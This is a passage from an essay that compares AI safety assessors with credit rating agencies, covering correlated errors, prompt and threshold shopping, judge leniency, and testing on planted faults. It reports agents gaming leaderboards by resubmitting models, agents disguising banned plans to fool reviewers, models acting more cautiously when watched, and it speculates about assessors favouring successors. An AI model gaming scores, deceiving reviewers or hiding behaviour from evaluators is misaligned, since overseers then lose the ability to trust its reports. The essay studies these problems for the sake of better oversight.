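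| | Independent errors | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| One assessor misses the fault | 10% | 10% |
| All three miss it | 0.1% | about 8% |
| All five miss it, if there are five | 0.001% | about 8% |
| Chance that a model has the fault after one clean report | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Chance after three clean reports | 0.025% | about 2% |

The last two rows assume that a fifth of models have the fault and that the assessors never raise a false alarm. When the assessors' errors share a cause, the developer learns almost nothing new from the second and third reports. Testing each assessor separately would not reveal the problem, because the individual error rates are the same in both columns. The CDO models were vulnerable to correlation in the same way.

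The same arithmetic applies to running one assessor several times. Three runs are nearly as good as three independent assessors if it misses faults at random, but repetition doesn't help if it always misses the same kind. *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (Kinne, 2026) describes an Anthropic paper that found one model's failures vary more from one attempt to the next as tasks get harder. This would make rerunning it more useful.

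This does not contradict Kim and colleagues or Goel and colleagues, who compared different models on the same questions. A model can vary more from run to run and still often make the same mistakes as other models. Kinne's own objection is that the paper measures the consistency of answers on benchmarks with known solutions. That provides little evidence about whether a model's judgements stay accurate in open-ended work, which has no answer key.

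### Choosing the assessor, the prompt and the threshold

A developer can influence the verdict without paying anyone, by choosing the assessor, writing its prompt (the assessor's instructions) and setting the threshold at which a score counts as a failure. It can try a hundred combinations of these in an afternoon, whereas an arranger who wanted another rating before 2008 had to approach another agency, and only three mattered.

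As with rating shopping, a developer that publishes only the most favourable of several assessments will overstate its model's safety, even if each assessment is unbiased. The best of a hundred will overstate it by about 2.5 times the typical error, or about 5 points on a 100-point scale if the typical error is 2 points. In practice the overstatement would usually be smaller, because a hundred versions of a prompt given to the same assessor will share many of their errors.

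AI agents have already behaved this way. In 26 of the 39 cases of cheating that Chen and colleagues confirmed, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. One agent described the process as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of these attempts reached the top three on its leaderboard. Chen and colleagues also note a related bias in their own comparison with human researchers, which set the best of about 150 automated methods against a few human ideas that nobody had been able to revise.

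The choice of prompt can change a judge model's verdict even when nobody intends it to. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, showed judge models an AI response and asked whether it broke a rule, first giving them the rule alone and then as part of a longer set. In one example, the response told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks, without recommending a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked the response against only the rule on giving regulated advice, but found none when it checked the same response against OpenAI's whole rulebook.

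Nearly all of the inconsistencies went in this lenient direction, and they increased with the number of rules for every model tested. Clearer rules and further training helped, but asking the judge to reason step by step did not reliably do so. A developer that wants a favourable result can therefore give the assessor the whole rulebook at once, though a developer may also do this only to save money, because checking a thousand rules one at a time costs much more.

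Anthropic warned in November that seemingly minor choices, such as how the answer options are arranged, can change the result of a safety test. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company wrote that calling a model safer than its predecessor means the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". Anthropic recommended checking AI graders against human experts and recording the settings so that others can repeat the test.

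None of this shows that any developer has deliberately searched for a lenient assessor. An honest team could end up with one gradually if it adjusts the prompt after each apparent false alarm but searches less hard for faults the assessor has missed. Moody's chief risk officer described analysts giving way in a similar manner, through a series of reasonable conversations. With an AI assessor, however, every prompt and result can be logged, so an outsider with access to the logs could count how many versions the developer tried. Brundage and colleagues propose a simpler protection: letting auditors define the measures themselves instead of checking the ones a company has picked.

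### Habits from training and possible aims

The favouritism that Goel and colleagues measured can occur without a motive. A judge model that has learned the same false fact as another model will mark the other model's mistake as correct. This could happen even if the judge could not identify the other model, so hiding the name would not remove the bias.

Training may also teach a model to behave differently depending on who is asking. In August 2026 the evaluator Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that the effects were small on average, but that models tended to answer more cautiously and reason longer and more critically when the person asking appeared to work for an AI company. A model might therefore assess more strictly when its developer is watching than when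 it is working unobserved.

The idea that a model could favour its successor to serve its own aims is much more speculative. It might have learned aims that the successor shares, or it might prefer not to expose a fault that it also has. The experiments described here do not test for either. Chen and colleagues did find that in 8 of the 39 confirmed cases, an agent disguised a banned plan to get a reviewer to approve it. But those agents were trying to raise a score, as the researchers had told them to, and none of the disguised plans reached the top three.

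That is evidence that an AI agent may mislead an AI reviewer when it has something to gain, but not that the reviewer would go along with the deception. The concern may grow as the systems improve, and OpenAI acknowledges that more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

### Whether a model has a reputation to lose

Reputation restrains a certifier only if it has something to lose. When the assessor is an AI model, it is unclear who would bear the loss. The developer may lose sales, and an outside evaluator may lose the public's trust, but the model earns no income from either. Retraining or deleting the model would be a penalty only if it had aims that this would frustrate and could foresee it happening. Such a model might behave well to avoid the penalty, but its aims would also be a reason to doubt its verdicts.

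Another difficulty is that one copy of a model can hardly have a reputation separate from that of the other copies. A human analyst has a stake in his own record because a manager can dismiss him for carelessness and keep the rest. But thousands of copies of a model have the same learned behaviour, and a copy may remember nothing of its work once the session ends. In the study by Chen and colleagues, each new attempt began as a fresh session whose only record of earlier attempts was a file of notes.

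The copies have one advantage. If someone discovers that one copy passes a certain kind of fault, the others probably will too, and the developer can correct them all at once. Investors who discovered that one analyst at Moody's was lenient learned much less about the other analysts.

Errors may also come to light too late to affect the assessor. If Anthropic is developing its systems twice as fast as a year ago, it may have retired an assessor before a rare fault appears in a model that the assessor approved. The company can still be blamed, so the reputation argument applies to the people who selected the assessor. That argument is weaker if their competitors' models make the same mistakes. The rating agencies kept their customers after 2008 partly because the alternatives had been wrong too.

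An AI assessor's lack of a stake helps in one respect. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, worries that evaluators who work inside a company will go for Friday drinks with the staff and find it hard to criticise their friends. An AI assessor has no such friendships, and it does not depend on being invited back, as evaluators with limited access do.

### Testing assessors on planted faults

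The best argument for AI assessors is that people can test them in ways that were never practical with rating analysts. Testers can plant known faults in sound models or code, mix these with clean examples, and count the faults the assessor misses and the false alarms it raises. If it catches all of 300 planted faults, one can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 1 per cent of faults of that kind. Telling a careful rating agency from a lenient one by the defaults on AAA securities would take much longer.

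Planted faults can also reveal errors that assessors share, if all the assessors are tested on the same cases. In the example of three assessors that each miss 10 per cent, each would miss about 50 of 500 planted faults whether or not their errors were independent. But the expected number of faults missed by all three would be less than one if their errors were independent, and about 40 with the shared cause.

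Researchers can also rerun an assessor with one detail changed. If its verdict on the same transcript changes when they replace one company's name with another, the name must have influenced it. They can also compare old and new versions of an assessor on the same cases. That comparison would have shown how much S&P gained by delaying its mortgage model. A human committee would remember the case, and no agency would have paid it to grade the same deal a hundred times. Chen and colleagues put the cost of one of their research agents at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers.

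Human judgement is an imperfect standard for these tests. Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied how often people disagree on questions such as whether a comment is toxic or a chatbot's answer is safe. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*, they found that the usual three to five raters per example are often too few and that reliable results generally need more than ten. A developer that checks its AI grader against two experts may be measuring the experts' differences as much as the grader's errors.

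Developers can also test an assessor on past faults in their own systems. In one retrospective analysis, AI review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on Anthropic's claude.ai service, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Those bugs had got past existing checks, so catching a third of them would be a real gain if people kept reviewing code too. The figure doesn't cover bugs that people caught and the AI would have missed. That limitation matters because human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder, so there is pressure to replace it.

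Faults that nobody has thought of are the hardest to plant. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures as a problem for automated research, because an agent has nothing to improve against without a test. Planted faults may also be cruder than real ones. An assessor that finds every obvious backdoor in code might still miss a model that behaves badly once in a million conversations. A test based on planted faults then has the same limits as a rating agency's record on corporate bonds.

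An assessor may also recognise that it is being tested. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says that older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person they were talking to, but that newer models' reasoning no longer shows this. Chiodo recommends observing models when they do not think anyone is looking. Steinhardt is not convinced that reviewing random samples of ordinary use would be enough, because it finds problems only after they have happened. He says his field does not really know how to solve this.

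A developer that knows the planted faults can adjust the assessor until it finds them all, as arrangers adjusted deals until they passed S&P's software. An outside body could keep the faults secret and replace them regularly, but it would need people who can invent convincing faults in the most advanced systems, and most of those people work for the developers.
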